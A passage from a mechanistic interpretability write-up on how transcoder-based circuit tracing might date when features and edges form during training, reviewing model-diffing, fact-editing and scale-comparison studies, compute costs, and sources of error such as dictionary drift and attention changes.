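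A crosscoder with shared activations can't split the rise between the activation and the connection, because it gives the feature one activation on this prompt for all checkpoints. If that activation is 2, the connection would have to be 0.1 to represent the early contribution of 0.2, and the connection's increase of 0.4 would account for the whole rise of 0.8 (2 × 0.4). The activation's share would be zero even if the activation had changed in the model. The crosscoders used for training checkpoints also cover one layer at a time, so they don't provide edges between layers.

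The split requires a transcoder whose features keep their identity but have a separate activation at each checkpoint. *DifFRACT* does something similar for models that generate images by removing noise in steps. Its transcoders take the step as an input, and its graphs show influence moving from the text part of the model to the image part as the picture forms. But those steps all occur in one run of a trained model, so the weights don't change between them.

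### Models before and after a known change

Two points in time are enough to establish whether a step came before or after a stage of training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training it further. At each layer they kept the original MLP and trained a transcoder T to add only what the further training had changed:

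h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_original(h′_ℓ) + T(h′_ℓ)

Attention comes from the reasoning model. Every transcoder feature in a trace therefore represents a change made by the later training, while the rest of the MLP computation existed before that training.

They traced a response in which the model had correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The largest contributions to "Wait" came from new features that promote hesitation words. These took input from token embeddings and from new features that respond to the prompt's formatting. Almost nothing came from the "70", and no new feature checked the answer. The later training seems to have added a reflex to write "Wait", although the original MLP layers may already do some checking that the graph doesn't show.

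Interventions supported the trace. Removing the two groups of features, 2.5 per cent of the total, cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues then added features to a version of the reasoning model with the original MLP layers. The frequency was 1.5 with the hesitation features alone and 0.2 with the formatting features alone, but adding both restored the full rate. These results are good evidence for an interaction between two groups of features that the later training changed. They are weaker evidence that the model learned both groups from scratch, because a transcoder feature can also represent an old output that the model now writes in a slightly different direction.

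*Circuit-Diff* studies a smaller change, an edit to a single fact. In one example, the researchers changed the MLP weights of Gemma 2 2B so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They traced the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same cross-layer transcoder. Features active on text about the Louvre disappeared, and features for Rome, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes appeared.

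The raw comparison flagged far too many features, with new ones making up 94.4 per cent of the edited graphs across 500 edits. The researchers then kept only features whose change exceeded the 99th percentile of changes on prompts about unedited facts, which left 14 per cent. Comparisons of checkpoints would need a similar threshold, but training affects every prompt, so there are no unaffected prompts to set it with. A possible substitute is to train two dictionaries on the same checkpoint and treat the differences between their graphs as noise.

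Two other studies cover parts of the procedure. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares the graphs of models trained on different mixtures of languages, but doesn't follow a feature's history. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the 1,000 highest-scoring edges between components, on identical prompts, before and after further training. Components keep their places in the model, so this avoids the matching problem, but a connection between two components can stay strong while the features it carries change.

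### Why model size can't stand in for training time

Other studies compare feature circuits across models of different sizes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always chose "a".

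In the largest model's graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". The 4 and 8 billion parameter models have similar planning features, but far fewer were active when the models got the answer wrong. Multiplying those features' activations by five made "an" much more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the planning features work partly through later ones.

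*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* studied systems that let a chatbot remember facts between conversations. The model writes a fact down, manages the store by deciding whether to add, update or delete an entry, and later reads entries to answer questions. For each operation, the researchers removed the ten features that recurred most often in its graphs. They measured how much this changed the probability of the model's answer, compared with removing random features from the same layers:

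| Qwen-3 model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| 4 billion | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| 8 billion | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| 14 billion | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

The paper concludes that circuits for managing memories appear in smaller models than circuits for their content do. Two Gemma 3 models showed the same order. A second memory system did not show this order, because its more structured form of writing already had a sizeable effect in the smallest model.

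These results compare models of different sizes, so they don't show that a network learns to manage memories first and to write and read them later. If they did, the fall in the Manage column above 4 billion parameters would mean that a network gains the ability to manage memories during training and then loses most of it. The fall has other explanations. Larger models spread at least some of this work over more features, and when the researchers removed 100 features instead of ten, the effect on writing in the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.224 to 0.358.

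The models have different weights, between 28 and 40 layers, and separate transcoders, so both studies match features by what they do. This is a reasonable way to compare mechanisms, but it can't show that one feature is an earlier version of another, because no feature in the small model ever became a feature in the large one.

A small model may be missing a step because it lacks the capacity to learn it however long it trains, whereas an early checkpoint of a large model may not have learned it yet. Larger models also do not necessarily learn a task sooner, as Tigges and colleagues found with Pythia.

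*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that models may learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss. Comparing finished models can't test this hypothesis about the order of learning, but tracing the "accountant" prompt at checkpoints of one sufficiently large model could. If the hypothesis is right, the connection from "accountant" to "an" should grow only after progress on easier predictions has slowed.

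### The cost of each checkpoint

Tracing takes little compute once the transcoders exist. The planning experiments take about a day on one H200 GPU. Most of the compute goes into training the transcoders, and the amount depends heavily on their size. Hu and colleagues estimate that ordinary transcoders with about 8,000 features per layer, for a model with 7 billion parameters, take 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. Their own method takes about five times as many operations, and ran for four and a half days on two A100 GPUs. At the same speed, training ordinary transcoders for 32 checkpoints would take one A100 about two months. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed for a much larger cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B. By that estimate, training one for each of 32 checkpoints would take more than 120,000 hours on an H100.

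Researchers can save compute by concentrating on periods of rapid change. Bayazit and colleagues chose Pythia 1B checkpoints between 128 million and 4 billion tokens because accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50 to over 90 per cent in that period. Starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one would save more. With SAE-Track, each later dictionary needed at most 5 per cent of the first one's training, so a series of 32 would need at most 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55 times as much training as the first alone.

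That figure comes from sparse autoencoders, and transcoders may need more. To find out, researchers could train two sets of transcoders at five checkpoints of a small Pythia model, one from scratch and one starting each checkpoint from the previous checkpoint's transcoders, then trace the same prompts with both sets. If the same edges first appeared at different checkpoints in the two sets, the shortcut would have failed, and the procedure would be practical only for small models or small dictionaries.

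### Features that drift

Even a small change to a model can make a fixed dictionary fit it less well. In *Circuit-Diff*, editing one fact lowered the replacement score on prompts about that fact by about 0.3 but barely changed scores on unedited facts. Pretraining changes a model far more, so the final checkpoint's dictionary is unlikely to work on checkpoints before about step 1,000, when most of Pythia's emergent features changed direction.

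If researchers retrain the dictionary, they have to separate changes in the model from changes in the dictionary. *Circuit-Diff* does this by tracing the original and the edited model with both the original and the retrained dictionary, which produces four graphs. If the two dictionaries give different results on the original model, the dictionary has drifted. After one edit it had hardly changed, but this is weak reassurance because the retraining stopped after only 100 steps. After 50 edits, the similarity between the two dictionaries' results on the original model had fallen from about 0.98 to about 0.2, so the comparison no longer isolated the effect of the edits.

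The same four-way comparison would work on neighbouring checkpoints, with several dictionaries that differ only in their random seed. Suppose two features in a trace seem to form 5,000 training steps apart. If changing the seed moves either date by 10,000 steps, researchers can't tell which formed first. They could then try dating groups of related features, which may be more stable than single ones.

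### Steps that depend on attention

An edge can grow because a head starts attending to the right position, even if the features and the head's other weights stay the same. Recomputing the edge at each checkpoint would show the increase but not its cause.

The existing comparisons share this gap. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports no detectable signal, but this result covers only the path through the MLP layers. Hu and colleagues found that the original model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2 per cent of tokens. Giving the original model the reasoning model's attention and embeddings, while keeping the original MLP layers, reduced this to 28.5 per cent. Changes outside the MLP layers therefore affect the predictions, and the transcoder features don't explain those changes.

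Researchers could measure attention's effect on an edge's growth by running an early checkpoint with a later checkpoint's attention patterns. If this brought the edge most of the way to its later strength, attention would explain most of the growth, and researchers relying on a history of MLP features would misidentify the cause. Induction is a good first test because researchers already know roughly when its heads form. For steps that depend on attention in this way, they would also need to trace what directs the attention at each checkpoint.

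### Errors that change with training

When a dictionary fits some checkpoints better than others, as the crosscoder that Bayazit and colleagues trained on Pythia did, the difference in fit can look like learning. Suppose a feature's true contribution is 0.5 at an early checkpoint, but the dictionary captures only 0.2 and leaves 0.3 in the error term. If the dictionary captures the full contribution of 1 at the final checkpoint, the edge appears to grow by 0.8 when it really grew by 0.5.

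Completeness is a weak indicator of this, since it fell by only about 0.06 in *Circuit-Diff* when the replacement score fell by 0.3. A more direct check is to train several dictionaries of different quality on one checkpoint and compare their edges. If an edge varies as much between those dictionaries as it does between checkpoints, its history is unreliable.

A small network with a known training history would provide a stricter test. Researchers could train a network like the one in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). They could train it on the two XORs first and on their combination later, then check whether the procedure recovers that order. They should include per-layer transcoders, because the paper's cross-layer transcoder used no features in the second layer, which would leave the second step without a date.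 If the procedure got the order wrong in a network with 16 possible inputs, researchers would have little reason to trust its dates for a language model.
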